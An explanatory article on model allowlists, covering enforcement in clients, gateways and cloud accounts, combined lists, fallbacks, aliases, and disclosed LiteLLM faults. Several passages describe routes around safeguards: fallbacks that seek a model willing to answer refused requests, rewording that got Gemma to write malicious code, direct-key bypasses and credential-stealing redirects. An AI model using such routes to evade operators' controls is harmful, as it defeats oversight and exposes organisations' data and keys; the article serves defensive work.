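# Model allowlists: restricting which language models a program may call

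## What a model allowlist is and what it is meant to prevent

A model allowlist is a list of the language models that a program may call. A check between the program and the models allows requests for listed models and refuses all others. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the program, decides which models are on the list.

Model allowlists are needed because of how programs reach language models. Most programs that use a model send text over a network to a company that runs it, and each request specifies the model with a short string called the model identifier. Anyone who can edit the program can edit that string, and if one account gives access to many models, that edit alone can switch the program to a different one. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose safety training someone has removed, describes a commercial marketplace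 that offers 144 models through one service, including both mainstream models from large developers and models advertised as uncensored. A script can switch from one kind to the other without anyone in the organisation buying, installing or signing anything.

### The path of one request

A script that summarises customer complaints might be twenty lines long and hold a network address, an access key, a model identifier and the text of a complaint. When the programmer runs it, a summary comes back a few seconds later. In that time, as many as five separate choices determine which model writes the summary.

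A model identifier does not always specify one fixed model. OpenAI lists both gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, a dated name for one snapshot of the model. Other identifiers are only aliases. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, it made gpt-5.6 point to gpt-5.6-sol, one of the family's three models, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A programmer who uses the alias lets the provider choose which model it refers to.

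The endpoint, the network address that receives the request, matters as much. The same identifier sent to a different address reaches a different machine and possibly a different company. The address may belong to the model's developer, a cloud company or the programmer's own laptop. It may also belong to a gateway, a server that applies an organisation's rules to its model requests and forwards them to providers, or to an API reseller, a third party that passes requests on to a provider or claims to. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another.) Small differences in the address also matter. Since August 2026, OpenAI has let customers choose the region that processes a request by adding a prefix to the domain name.

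Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Several companies may therefore sell access to the same model, so the provider is a further choice, and providers may run the model differently. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can cut its costs by serving a compressed version, and that a busy provider may shift requests to another variant to balance its load.

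Other software may also choose a model on the script's behalf. A router picks one of several models for each request, for example by price or difficulty. A fallback is a second model that takes over when the first fails or is unavailable. *Restrict Model Access*, a page in the manual for the gateway program LiteLLM, describes general fallbacks, fallbacks for requests too long for the first model, and fallbacks for requests that the first model rejected on safety grounds. The last kind deserves particular attention when writing an allowlist, because it is meant to find a model that will answer what the first would not. An operator who checks only the model named in the script will miss it.

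The program receives the answer as text, perhaps with a little metadata. The party that ran the model supplies any model name included with the answer, so the name is weak evidence of which model was used.

### Refusing by default

An allowlist permits only what someone has approved, while a denylist permits everything except what someone has banned. Older security writing calls these a "whitelist" and a "blacklist". According to CodePath, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has replaced those words across its guidance.

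A denylist causes less friction and might be enough in a small, settled market, but the market for models is large and changing. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a public library of models, reported more than two million models by the end of 2025. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* puts the number of public model repositories at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, an increase of more than 2,000 a day. Many are altered copies of other models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day derived from a single family, the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba.

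Copies that rarely refuse requests are a small but growing part of this flow. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before a tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Other accounts then repackage each original 2.4 times on average, so banning one repository leaves the repackaged versions in place. A denylist of model names would be out of date within a day.

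These totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because about half of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads each, and most operators will never come across them. The 200 most popular models made up 49.6% of all downloads, so a short allowlist may cover a good deal of what programmers want. Errors in an allowlist are also easier to notice. If an operator leaves out a good model, somebody's request fails and they complain, whereas a bad model missing from a denylist will probably go unnoticed because requests for it succeed.

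### From approved programs to approved models

Security teams have kept lists of permitted programs for much longer than lists of permitted models. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) set out the method in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They contrast it with antivirus software, which blocks what it recognises as bad and lets the rest run. A list of permitted programs blocks everything that isn't on it, which they say can make it significantly more effective against previously unseen malware. They also describe a "graylist" of items not yet judged either way, where a newly released model would belong.

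NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* defines allowlisting in control CM-7(5). The organisation identifies the programs that may run, denies all others, and reviews the list at an interval it chooses. FedRAMP, the US scheme for approving cloud services for federal use, requires a review at least quarterly and whenever something changes, according to Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*. A quarter is a long time between reviews of a model allowlist, because OpenAI alone released seven general-purpose language models between the start of September and the end of November 2026.

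A list needs some way of recognising what is on it, and this is where the comparison with programs starts to strain.

| What identifies a program | Weakness noted by Sedgewick and colleagues | Nearest equivalent for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| File path | Admits any file that someone puts in the folder | Endpoint |
| Filename | Stays the same when someone replaces the file | Model identifier |
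| Publisher | Admits all of a publisher's products, including old versions with known faults | Provider |
| Cryptographic hash | Changes with every update, so the list needs constant upkeep | None that the customer can compute |

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend combining hashes with publishers' digital signatures and advise against relying on a filename alone. An operator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines can follow that advice, since the model is a set of files. A customer of a hosted model never holds the files and has only the model's identifier to check, which is equivalent to a filename.

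A hosted model can change while its identifier stays the same. OpenAI updated the model behind the identifier chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The company announces these updates and recommends other models for production use. Models whose identifiers don't include "latest" can also change. OpenAI released gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna on 22 September and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, advising customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An operator who tested and approved either model in those three days had approved a version that the fix then replaced. The fix was an improvement, but a change that made the model worse could have been released under the same identifier.

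Dated snapshots narrow the gap, but the customer still has to trust the provider about what runs behind them. They also expire. The November 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.1, for example, shuts down in April 2027. Two deployments can also count as the same model without running the same file. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped models, observes that an honest provider may serve the right model in a different way from the one an auditor would choose.

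### The harms, and two kinds of suspect model

Operators keep these lists for several reasons, and a list of identifiers serves some of them better than others.

A model allowlist is meant to prevent harmful output, such as abuse, dangerous instructions or malicious code that an approved model would have declined to write. It is also meant to prevent planted faults, which are harder to spot because generated code can work and still contain a security hole. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attackers secretly biased code-completion tools towards insecure suggestions, and other research on model files built to do damage, such as deleting files, while the model runs. Both harms depend heavily on which model is running, so a list of acceptable models is a sensible remedy.

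To prevent data leaks, the list has to cover endpoints as well as models, because every request sends its text to whoever runs the endpoint. In the complaints script, that text includes customers' names and grievances, and an approved model at an unapproved address leaks as much of it as an unapproved model would. The list has to cover endpoints to prevent legal breaches too. Since October 2026, eligible OpenAI customers have been able to accept a "business associate agreement", a contract used under US health-privacy law, in their account settings. A hospital that signs it does not thereby have such a contract with any other provider a script might call.

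Controlling cost is the weakest reason for a model allowlist. Calling the wrong model can be expensive, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at twenty times the price of GPT-6 Luna for both input and output. But a spending cap, which OpenAI added in July 2026, limits spending more directly.

An unvetted model is not the same as an uncensored one, though people often confuse the two complaints. A model is unvetted if it has not had the checks an operator makes before adding a model to its list. An uncensored model is one that somebody has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses a request. On its first day, a new model from a large developer is unvetted for nearly every operator, however readily it refuses. A security team may also vet an uncensored model, find that it suits their work and approve it for their own use only. OpenAI offers something close to this with GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it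 trained for tasks such as penetration testing and which customers can use only after separate approval.

An allowlist permits only models that have passed vetting, so it keeps out uncensored models only if the vetting screens them out. There is a fair case for making this an explicit test. Oesch and colleagues accept that people often run uncensored models for legitimate reasons, such as creative writing. They still advise companies to treat such a model as a security risk, much like an installed administrator's tool, because an intruder who finds one can ask it directly for malicious code.

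### Who makes an unlisted call

Developers probably make many calls to unlisted models to save money. At the launch prices above, swapping GPT-6 Sol for GPT-6 Luna cuts the bill by 95%, and a developer may not think of the swap as a security decision.

A user whose request has just been refused has another reason to switch models. If the application lets users type in a model name or edit a settings file, they can look for a model that will comply.

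Sometimes a program uses a model that nobody inside the organisation chose. Programmers copy scripts and configuration files from public sites, along with the default model set in them. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could be used for good or ill. About 16% of the total were document-processing tools, which somebody might well install without considering which model they use.

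An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running code and using other software, can also write the model call itself. OpenAI offers a test feature that lets a model delegate work to subagents. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (news.baeke.info, 2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, says coding agents are becoming a direct source of traffic to the model library. A rule written only in the staff handbook will not stop an agent that has not been given the handbook.

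When the developer, the user, the script's author or the agent calls an unlisted model, the request contains the model's name, so a gateway can check it if the request passes through one. The operator's list cannot detect model substitution, in which the script asks for a listed model, the gateway approves the request, and a dishonest reseller returns text from a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* considers a provider that substitutes the model for only a small share of requests, which saves less money but leaves most answers genuine and makes the fraud much harder to catch.

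### Misuse of a listed model

Even an allowlist that works perfectly restricts only which models a program can call, not what people ask those models to do or how they use the replies.

Lists of approved programs have long had this limit. Oesch and colleagues describe "living off the land" attacks, in which intruders use tools already on the machine instead of bringing in malware. One such tool is the Windows command tool PowerShell, which organisations typically allowlist. They cite a 2023 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that six in ten detections indicated such techniques rather than traditional malware.

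Oesch and colleagues then built a demonstration of the same thing with language models: a script that uses whatever model it finds on the victim's computer to write the missing parts of a malicious program. They tested it with Google's Gemma, an ordinary open-weight model with its refusals in place. In preliminary tests, a version of Gemma declined an openly malicious request but complied once the researchers reworded it. A careful operator could easily have had Gemma on its allowlist. A gateway would not have helped either, because the requests never left the machine. The defences they propose instead address how models are used: logging and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, limiting the tools it can reach, and letting people who don't need code generation switch it off.

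## How gateways, clients and cloud accounts enforce the list

An operator can enforce a model allowlist in the program that makes the request, at a gateway, in the cloud account that supplies the models, or where traffic leaves the network. Most public information about these checks comes from vendors' manuals. Manuals are good evidence of the intended behaviour and of the gaps vendors admit to, but not of how well the checks work in practice.

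| Enforcement point | Information the check can use | Requests that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Client program | The user's choice of model, and the models the program picks for its own side tasks | Those from any other program, or from a client with altered settings |
| Gateway | The caller's credential, the model identifier and the text of the request | Those sent straight to a provider |
| Cloud account | The model, often its version, and the account or role asking for it | Those to other clouds or other accounts |
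| Outbound network | The destination address | Those for any model at a permitted address, or for a model on the machine itself |

### What each check has to go on

The client program is the first point where a request can be checked against the list. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a setting, availableModels, that lists the permitted models. Claude Code applies the list to the model a user picks from the menu and to the models requested by subagents, saved commands and background tasks. A client can hide unlisted models from the user and explain why a request was refused, but it can't control other programs on the same laptop.

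A gateway handles requests from any program that sends them there. Each request carries a credential, so the gateway can apply a different list to each team. *APIM Policy Patterns for AI Governance* (Thornton, 2026) recommends keeping these per-team lists separate from the cloud account's rules. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the account rules limit which models the company may have, and the gateway checks whether a particular caller may use one of them.

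A gateway also has to find the model identifier before it can check it. LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models, has a gateway in beta that can limit callers to selected models. When this limit is on, the gateway blocks any request whose model field is missing, is not text, or appears twice. A duplicated field is a risk because two programs may read it differently, so the gateway could approve one name while the provider acts on the other.

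The three largest cloud companies check models against the allowlist at different points. Azure's built-in rule applies when someone deploys a model (sets it up for use). According to Microsoft, the administrator lists approved publishers and approved model IDs, including version numbers, and chooses between Deny, which blocks deployment of unlisted models, and Audit, which only reports it. A new rule needs at least 15 minutes to take effect. Names are case-sensitive, so wrong capitalization can block an approved model.

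Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy* describes a rule that Azure checks at deployment to limit which models a developer may include in a router. If an administrator later withdraws approval from a model that a router already uses, Azure flags the deployment as noncompliant, which can take up to 24 hours. Somebody then has to remove the model or delete the deployment.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) can check every call to Bedrock, its service for hosted models. *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* gives sample rules that deny every model except those on a list, and administrators can apply such a rule to one account or to a whole organisation. Bedrock has two endpoints, and AWS's *Making inference requests* sets out different permissions for each. A rule about actions that begin with "bedrock:" doesn't cover those that begin with "bedrock-mantle:", for which AWS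 provides a separate model condition. An organisation that uses both endpoints therefore needs a rule for each.

Controls on buying models can't fully replace an allowlist. Administrators can restrict subscriptions to models sold through AWS's marketplace, but AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access* notes that Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Meta models aren't sold there. An administrator who wants to exclude those models has to deny them by model ID.

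Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* describes separate permissions for using, deploying and tuning a model, so an operator can approve a model for use without approving altered versions that its staff might make. Google's rule applies to everyone in the organisation, folder or project, so it cannot give two people in one project different lists. It covers only models in Model Garden, Google's catalogue, and not those that customers have put in a separate registry.

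A filter on outbound traffic can usually check only a request's destination, because encryption hides the rest. That is enough if the provider at that address serves only models the operator accepts, but not if the provider is a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter takes requests at one global domain and two regional ones, so a filter must admit the whole catalogue or none of it. Outbound filters also cannot block a model that runs on the same machine as the script, as in the Gemma demonstration by Oesch and colleagues.

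### Requests that go around the list

A gateway can enforce its allowlist only on requests that pass through it. Suppose a company's gateway permits one model, but a developer has a personal key for the same provider. A script that uses that key to send requests directly to the provider's address bypasses the list, and the gateway doesn't log those requests. The list's effectiveness therefore depends on who holds the provider keys and which addresses the company's machines can reach.

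If only the gateway holds the company's provider keys, a script that bypasses the gateway has no key to authenticate with. TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, describes a set-up in which developers have no API keys of their own. Instead, a program on each machine fetches a fresh gateway token tied to the developer's identity and writes it into Claude Code's settings.

Cloud companies offer rules for the same purpose. Bedrock has long-term keys and short-term ones that last up to 12 hours. AWS (2025) added conditions that let administrators control which kinds people can create and how long they last. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a rule that stops people from creating or using long-term keys, and a milder one that limits those keys to about a month. On Azure, Microsoft recommends disabling keys altogether, so that its sign-in system is the only way in, but Azure OpenAI Studio,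 a tool for development and testing, stops working without key access.

Even if a company holds its keys centrally, a developer can still open an account with another provider. An outbound rule can prevent this if it covers the whole machine. Anthropic gives an example of a rule that is too narrow, in which an administrator blocks Claude Code's web-fetching tool but leaves its command line open, so ordinary download programs can still reach any address. A list of permitted domains, enforced by the operating system, restricts those programs too.

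A domain list cannot distinguish a company account from a personal one at the same provider. For that, Anthropic refers administrators to Tenant Restrictions, a network control that limits which organisations' accounts people can use. Turbot sells software for governing cloud accounts. Its *aws-prevention v5.2.0* includes a control that makes Bedrock calls use a private network endpoint, and its *azure-prevention v5.2.0* (2026) adds one that limits an Azure AI account's outbound access to approved domains.

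A gateway list governs nearly all hosted models that staff can reach when both kinds of control are in place. Without either control, the list still catches accidental calls, such as those from copied scripts, but it will not stop someone who wants to use another model.

Exemptions inside the gateway need the same attention. The cloud company Vercel says in *AI Gateway Model Allowlist* that team owners can create a key that bypasses every restriction, and it advises giving such a key an expiry date. Models that a team registers itself also stay available whatever the list contains. The list does apply to requests sent through Vercel's gateway with a customer's own provider credentials, though an operator might expect them to be exempt.

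### The limits of a list inside the client

How easily users can bypass Claude Code's model list can depend on how the list is delivered. Anthropic calls settings delivered from its servers "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and warns that people on unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. For stronger enforcement, it recommends using management software to place the settings on the device, so that the operating system protects the file.

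Claude Code fetches server-delivered settings when it starts and then every hour. If the fetch fails on a machine that has never received them, the program starts without them and shows a warning in interactive sessions. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead, but then a network fault between the developer and Anthropic can prevent the developer from starting Claude Code.

Adding a gateway can accidentally remove the client's list. Claude Code fetches server-delivered settings only over a direct connection to Anthropic, so it skips them if a developer's environment points it at another address. An organisation that routes developers through a general-purpose gateway should put the client's settings on each device or rely on the gateway's own list. Automated jobs that use a key created in Anthropic's developer console also don't receive the settings from the company's Claude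 account, because the key belongs to a separate organisation.

Device files don't reach sessions that run on Anthropic's machines, so an organisation with cloud sessions needs server delivery as well. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source that contains any policy, and Anthropic notes that it shows no warning about the sources it skips. If an administrator puts a model list in a device file and a colleague later sets an unrelated rule in the web console, the console outranks the file and the model list stops applying. Administrators can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

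Anthropic's *Manage model access for your organization* excludes Claude Code in the desktop app from managed model settings, but the manual for those settings includes local desktop sessions. An operator who relies on the settings in the desktop app should test whether they apply there.

The same help page describes a stronger control for customers on the Enterprise plan. Administrators can disable a model for the whole organisation, and Anthropic's servers enforce the choice. Versions of Claude Code older than 2.1.199 still show a disabled model in the menu, but the servers reject requests for it. Administrators can't disable the Haiku models, which Anthropic keeps available so that every member has a model to use. The restriction also doesn't apply to service keys that belong to no particular user, or to Claude models that a company buys through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft.

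### What happens before anyone writes a rule

Most of these products, including LangChain, OpenRouter and Google Cloud, make every model available unless an administrator sets a policy. AWS used to require customers to enable each Bedrock model by hand, but now gives them automatic access to the serverless models in their region, subject to the account's ordinary permissions. Anthropic's models still need a one-time form. Existing blocks stayed in force after the change, but customers who had relied on the manual step as an informal allowlist lost that control, and AWS advises them to write explicit rules instead.

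DataRobot's *LLM gateway management* describes the opposite default. The company, which sells software for building and running AI systems, denies access to a model if no rule at any level covers it. This is inconvenient for new customers, who must allow at least one model before anyone can work, but a forgotten rule can't make a model available.

When a team owner turns on the allowlist in Vercel's gateway, Vercel adds every model then available, so that no existing program breaks. Models that arrive later are disabled until someone approves them. Vercel gives governance as a common reason for using the feature: a team wants to be sure that the gateway never serves a model it hasn't reviewed. But the initial list may include models nobody has reviewed, so the team has that assurance only after the owner has gone through them.

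An empty list means different things in different products. OpenRouter treats it as no restriction, so an administrator who deletes the last entry hoping to lock a key actually removes that key's own limit. LangChain avoids the ambiguity by requiring at least one model when an administrator chooses to permit selected models. In Claude Code, an empty list blocks every model a user might name, but the menu's Default option still works.

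Even with a full list, availableModels on its own normally leaves the Default option unrestricted, so an administrator who lists only Sonnet and Haiku may have developers running Opus. A second setting, enforceAvailableModels, applies the list to the default as well and replaces an excluded default with the first permitted model that is available. If no entry leads to an available model, Claude Code skips this enforcement and shows a warning only in debugging mode. Anthropic advises keeping at least one model on the list that is certain to be available.

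OpenRouter's lists belong to bundles of rules called guardrails. A new guardrail does nothing until someone assigns it to a member or a key, which an administrator could overlook. Each workspace also has a default guardrail that applies to all its traffic without assignment, so it is probably the better place for an organisation's main list.

### When several lists apply

Larger organisations often have a list for everyone, another for each team and a third for particular keys. Suppose the organisation allows models {A, B, C}, a team allows {B, C, D}, and one of that team's keys allows {C, D, E}. If a request must pass all three lists, the permitted set is their intersection:

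{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} ∩ {C, D, E} = {C}

C is the only model on all three lists. The team's list excludes A, and the key's list excludes B. D is missing only from the organisation's list, and E is only on the key's list.

Under this rule, another list can remove models but never add any, so a company can let team leaders edit their own lists without letting them permit models that the central list excludes. OpenRouter combines model lists this way across all the guardrails that apply to a request. If the administrator in the example empties the key's list, OpenRouter drops that restriction but still applies the organisation's and team's lists, so the permitted set grows from {C} to {B, C}.

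Other products combine the same lists differently, and the results vary widely.

| How the lists combine | Documented case | Models permitted in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A request must pass every list | OpenRouter's guardrails | C |
| The most specific list replaces the rest | LangChain, between levels | C, D, E |
| The central list replaces the rest | Claude Code, with a list in managed settings | A, B, C |
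| All the lists add up | Claude Code, with only user, project and local lists | A, B, C, D, E |
| Roles add up beneath a central limit | Claude Enterprise, with the team and key lists as two roles | B, C |

LangChain's rule lets a narrow policy grant more than a broad one. LangChain gives the example of a single key that needs a premium model the rest of the organisation cannot use. Replacement requires only one policy for this, whereas intersection would require the operator to add the model to the organisation's list and then exclude it from every other team's. But replacement also lets D and E reach users although the organisation never approved them, so it is safe only if the people who write key-level policies have the authority to overrule the organisation. By default, LangChain restricts that power to organisation administrators and operators. When two policies apply at the same level,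 such as those of two user groups, LangChain uses intersection instead.

Before version 2.1.175, Claude Code merged entries from a developer's own settings into the central list, so developers could extend it. Claude Code now uses only the central list if there is one. Otherwise, it still merges the user, project and local lists, which is reasonable for collecting preferences but enforces limits poorly.

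DataRobot lets an administrator set rules for a provider (the company whose computers run the model), a publisher (the company that made it) or a single model. The administrator can therefore approve a Claude model served by Anthropic but not the same model served by Bedrock. Vercel has separate lists for models and providers, and a request must pass both.

DataRobot instead applies only the most specific rule, so a rule for a model replaces the rule for its publisher, which replaces the rule for its provider. Suppose an administrator allows Bedrock for the whole organisation except contractors, and a colleague later adds a rule allowing the organisation to use one Bedrock model. The new rule doesn't carry over the exception, so contractors can now use that model. To keep them out, the colleague needed to repeat the denial in the new rule, since a denial overrides an approval at the same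 level. Deleting a rule can also widen access, because the model goes back to whatever the rule for its publisher or provider permits.

Google Cloud merges policies from the organisation, folder and project, and any explicit denial takes precedence. But a project's policy can be set to override its parent policies, and then a model that the folder denied becomes available in that project. An operator who relies on the central denial needs to control who can turn on the override.

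### Checking every step of a fallback

In the earlier example, where the key may use only C, the gateway might have a fallback from C to F. A request for C passes all three lists, but C is overloaded, so the gateway prepares to send the same text to F, which is on none of them. If the gateway checked only the original request, F would answer under an approval that covered only C. The gateway has to check F before sending the text, and return an error because F is not in {C}.

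The second check must use the caller's own lists, not only the organisation's. If the fallback led to B, the organisation's and team's lists would both permit it, but the key's list would not. Approving the fallback chain once, when an engineer writes it, is not enough, because the same chain may be allowed for one key and not for another on the same gateway. A fallback from C at one provider to C at another must also be checked against the provider list, because the text goes to a different company even though the model identifier passes.

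UiPath sells software that automates office work and lets customers connect their own models. Its *Restricting LLM calls to your own models* explains that connecting one doesn't block the models UiPath supplies, and that some products fall back to those by default if the customer's model is unreachable. A customer who connected a private model to keep its data in one place could therefore send data elsewhere during an outage. UiPath recommends a separate policy that blocks the models it supplies, so that the call fails instead. It also tells customers to check the audit log for blocked calls and for the model that handled each successful one.

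Claude Code removes unlisted models from a fallback chain when it reads the chain. It also checks the list when its safety classifiers trigger a fallback. For example, if they flag a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, the program normally resends it to Opus 4.8, but if the list excludes Opus 4.8, the request is refused. Anthropic documents one exception, in the mode where a classifier model decides which actions can go ahead without asking the user. If the list excludes the usual classifier model, a session on one of the Fable models uses an Opus model instead, and on providers other than Anthropic it does so without checking whether the list allows that model.

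LangChain blocks fallback chains and saved configurations unless the policy explicitly permits them. An administrator can approve a configuration by name, but the name refers to whatever the caller's workspace has saved under it. One organisation-level approval may therefore cover different configurations in different workspaces, and anyone who can edit those configurations can influence which models are used. Vercel's "virtual models", which are names that stand for other models, are easier to reason about because the gateway checks the underlying model.

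When every fallback model is checked against the allowlist, some requests fail during an outage that an unlisted fallback could have answered. Operators can avoid most of these failures by vetting the fallback along with the first-choice model and listing both. An operator who would not accept a model as a first choice has little reason to accept it as a fallback when the first choice is busy. Routers that choose a model based on a request's content need the same check on the model they choose.

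### Aliases, and what pinning costs

The model behind an alias can change over time, as with OpenAI's "latest" names, and it can also differ between providers. According to Anthropic's current manual, "sonnet" in Claude Code means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own service, Sonnet 4.6 on the Claude Platform on AWS, and Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. An operator could therefore test one of these models and deploy another without changing the allowlist.

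By default, Claude Code accepts later models whose names extend an entry in availableModels, so an entry for claude-opus-5 also permits Opus 5.5. Administrators can prevent this by requiring exact matches, which blocks each new version until they add it, or by denying particular versions by name. Claude Code versions before 2.1.283 ignore both settings, so administrators also have to set a minimum version.

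Cloud rules offer the same choice. One of AWS's sample policies permits a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every model whose name begins with "amazon.nova-". The first entry is pinned to one version, while the second will admit Nova models that Amazon hasn't yet released. Microsoft provides a custom Azure policy that checks a model's name and version together against the list, so a new version fails until someone approves it. Google makes customers name each model individually, so they can't approve a whole family at once, and it limits a policy to 500 entries.

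Pinning ties an approval to a specific model version, but it creates work. Each upgrade has to be vetted and the list edited, and often the programs have to change too. For Claude Code on the large clouds, Anthropic advised administrators to pin models before giving people access, then to update the pinned names and redeploy for each upgrade. Until that work is done, users go without the new version's improvements, including any security fixes the provider makes only in that version.

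Leaving models unpinned can also cause failures without notice. Anthropic warned that when an alias moves to a new model, people whose cloud accounts haven't enabled that model "will break silently". A strict account list makes this more likely because it blocks the new version until someone approves it. An operator who combines moving aliases with exact rules will therefore have outages at some releases, on dates set by the provider.

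Pinned versions suit automated jobs and anything that went through expensive testing, because an unnoticed change can do the most damage there. A family name is more reasonable for developers who choose models interactively, if the operator is willing to trust the maker's next release before testing it.

Operators need to check which model actually ran, even when they pin a name. Claude Code redirects requests for some older models to newer versions and normally displays a warning. It omits the warning when a script requests JSON output, so the script has to read the model's name from the result. Recording that name for every call lets an operator notice a redirect, provided the provider reports the name honestly.

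## Disclosed faults that let requests reach unlisted models

A correctly configured allowlist can still fail if the software that enforces it has a fault. Software makers usually publish an advisory when they fix a security fault, describing it and listing the affected versions. Many advisories also have a CVE number, which identifies the fault in a public catalogue. The gateway program LiteLLM has a long record of advisories. Its maker, BerriAI, publishes the source code, so anyone can look for faults in it.

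### When the check and the router disagree

A gateway uses the model identifier twice, first to decide whether the caller may use the model and then to decide where to send the request. If the two steps read the identifier from different places, the gateway may check one model and call another.

Until 2025, LiteLLM had a fault that let requests on its Azure-style route reach unlisted models. These requests can give the model identifier in the URL instead of the body, but the permission check read only the body and let the request through if it found no identifier there. Snyk's *Incorrect Permission Assignment for Critical Resource* (2025) rates the fault as high severity. BerriAI's *Enforce model access restrictions on Azure OpenAI route* fixes it by making the check read the URL when the body has no identifier. BerriAI also added a test that requests a model with a key limited to a different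 one and checks that the request is refused.

BerriAI's tests include a request with one identifier in the body and a different one in the address, and they require the check to use the one in the body. This works only if the routing code uses the same identifier. It is safer for a gateway to read the model, destination and any fallbacks from each request once, check those values, and build the outgoing request from them, so that the check and the routing can't use different values.

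A simpler fault, fixed earlier, was that LiteLLM checked only the first-choice model against the key's list, even when the caller's request also named fallback models. BerriAI's *ensure user has access to fallback models* extended the check to every fallback the caller names. Its test sends the same request with two keys, only one of which may use the fallback, and fails if the gateway accepts both.

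*LiteLLM* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of faults in open-source software, describes a similar mismatch in LiteLLM's login check, which could evaluate a different route from the one the server then ran. Under specific conditions, this let people use management functions without logging in. OSV scores the fault 9.5 out of 10 but adds that most deployments were safe, because another server in front of the gateway validated the part of the request at fault. Version 1.84.0 fixed the fault, and three later releases added further hardening.

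The order of the steps also matters. LiteLLM gives some video models internal IDs, and since v1.86.4 the gateway works out which model an ID refers to before it checks the caller's permissions and budget. The same release fixed the opposite fault, in which the permission check failed to recognise a permitted model because the gateway had removed part of its name from batch jobs. Users complain when permitted requests fail, so this kind of fault is likely to be found sooner than one that lets unpermitted requests through.

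A gateway that cannot find exactly one model identifier should refuse the request, as LangChain's does. It is also useful for a gateway to reject misplaced settings in its configuration file. Before *v1.100.0*, LiteLLM accepted certain router settings in the wrong place, never applied them, and forwarded them to the provider, where every request failed. It now rejects 43 such settings and states where each one belongs. The failed requests made the old mistake obvious, but if a gateway ignores a misplaced restriction, requests still succeed without the restriction being applied.

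### Destinations that the caller could set

In 2024 the LiteLLM gateway let callers choose where it sent their requests. OSV's *LiteLLM Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) vulnerability* (2024) explains that the gateway included the operator's OpenAI key with each such request, so a caller who chose their own server would receive the key. "Server-side request forgery" is the general name for faults that let an outsider make a server connect to a destination the outsider chooses.

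A list of model identifiers gives little protection here because it does not restrict endpoints. The stolen key does more harm, because whoever holds it can call the provider directly and use any model the account allows.

According to Miggo, LiteLLM's shared permission code did not check destinations, and the 2024 fix added a check. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* found that the new check examined only the top level of a request, so nested settings could still set a destination. In spring 2026, in the 1.83 series, BerriAI blocked one way of extracting keys through those settings.

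A broader fault of the same type remained, which BerriAI disclosed as GHSA-3cv6-jpf6-8222. *LiteLLM*, an entry in the NixOS security tracker, reproduces the advisory. Any logged-in user could redirect a call to a server they controlled and make the gateway send its stored provider credentials there. They could also make the gateway connect to internal services they might not have been able to reach themselves. The checks missed some sensitive settings entirely and others when they appeared in an unexpected part of the request. Lists of fallbacks were among those settings, so a gateway that checks the names of fallback models may also need to check where requests to each one go.

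According to SentinelOne, the fix applies the same checks to the body, the address and any form data. It should help, but it is in effect a denylist of dangerous settings, so its maintainers have to think of every such setting and every place it could appear. The alternative is to let only the operator set destinations. The caller picks a model by name, and the gateway looks up the address and key in its own configuration and refuses any request that supplies either. A developer who wants to try a new provider then has to ask an administrator to add it, which is reasonable when the gateway holds the whole company's keys.

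SentinelOne also recommends a firewall that lets the gateway connect only to approved providers, which would stop many redirected requests even if the gateway's own checks missed them. It advises operators to replace provider keys after upgrading, because the upgrade does not cancel stolen keys.

### Ordinary users who could change the configuration

LiteLLM's function for updating the running gateway's configuration did not check that the caller was an administrator (CVE-2026-35029). According to OSV, an ordinary user could therefore change the gateway's settings, read files on its server, take over other accounts and run their own code. Such a user could change the rules the permission check applies, so they wouldn't need to trick it.

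Müller's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* describes a fault that let everyone with an account use an administrators' feature for routing gateway traffic to any outside service. Müller, of the security company SEC Consult, reported the fault on 26 February 2026, and BerriAI released a fix on 1 April. The feature now requires the administrator role. No setting closed the gap, so operators who couldn't upgrade could only limit who held keys to the gateway.

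The attacker needed a valid gateway key (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026, *Security Update*). That rules out strangers on the internet, but if a company gives every developer a key, any of them meets this requirement, as does an intruder who steals a key.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* lists other ways to gain an administrator's powers. Two faults from 2024 let attackers use the same configuration function to run code on the server. Another fault, present before version 1.83.10, let a user who could reach the account-editing function change their own role to administrator. Operators who upgraded to 1.83.0 to fix CVE-2026-35029 therefore still had the role-change fault until they upgraded to 1.83.10.

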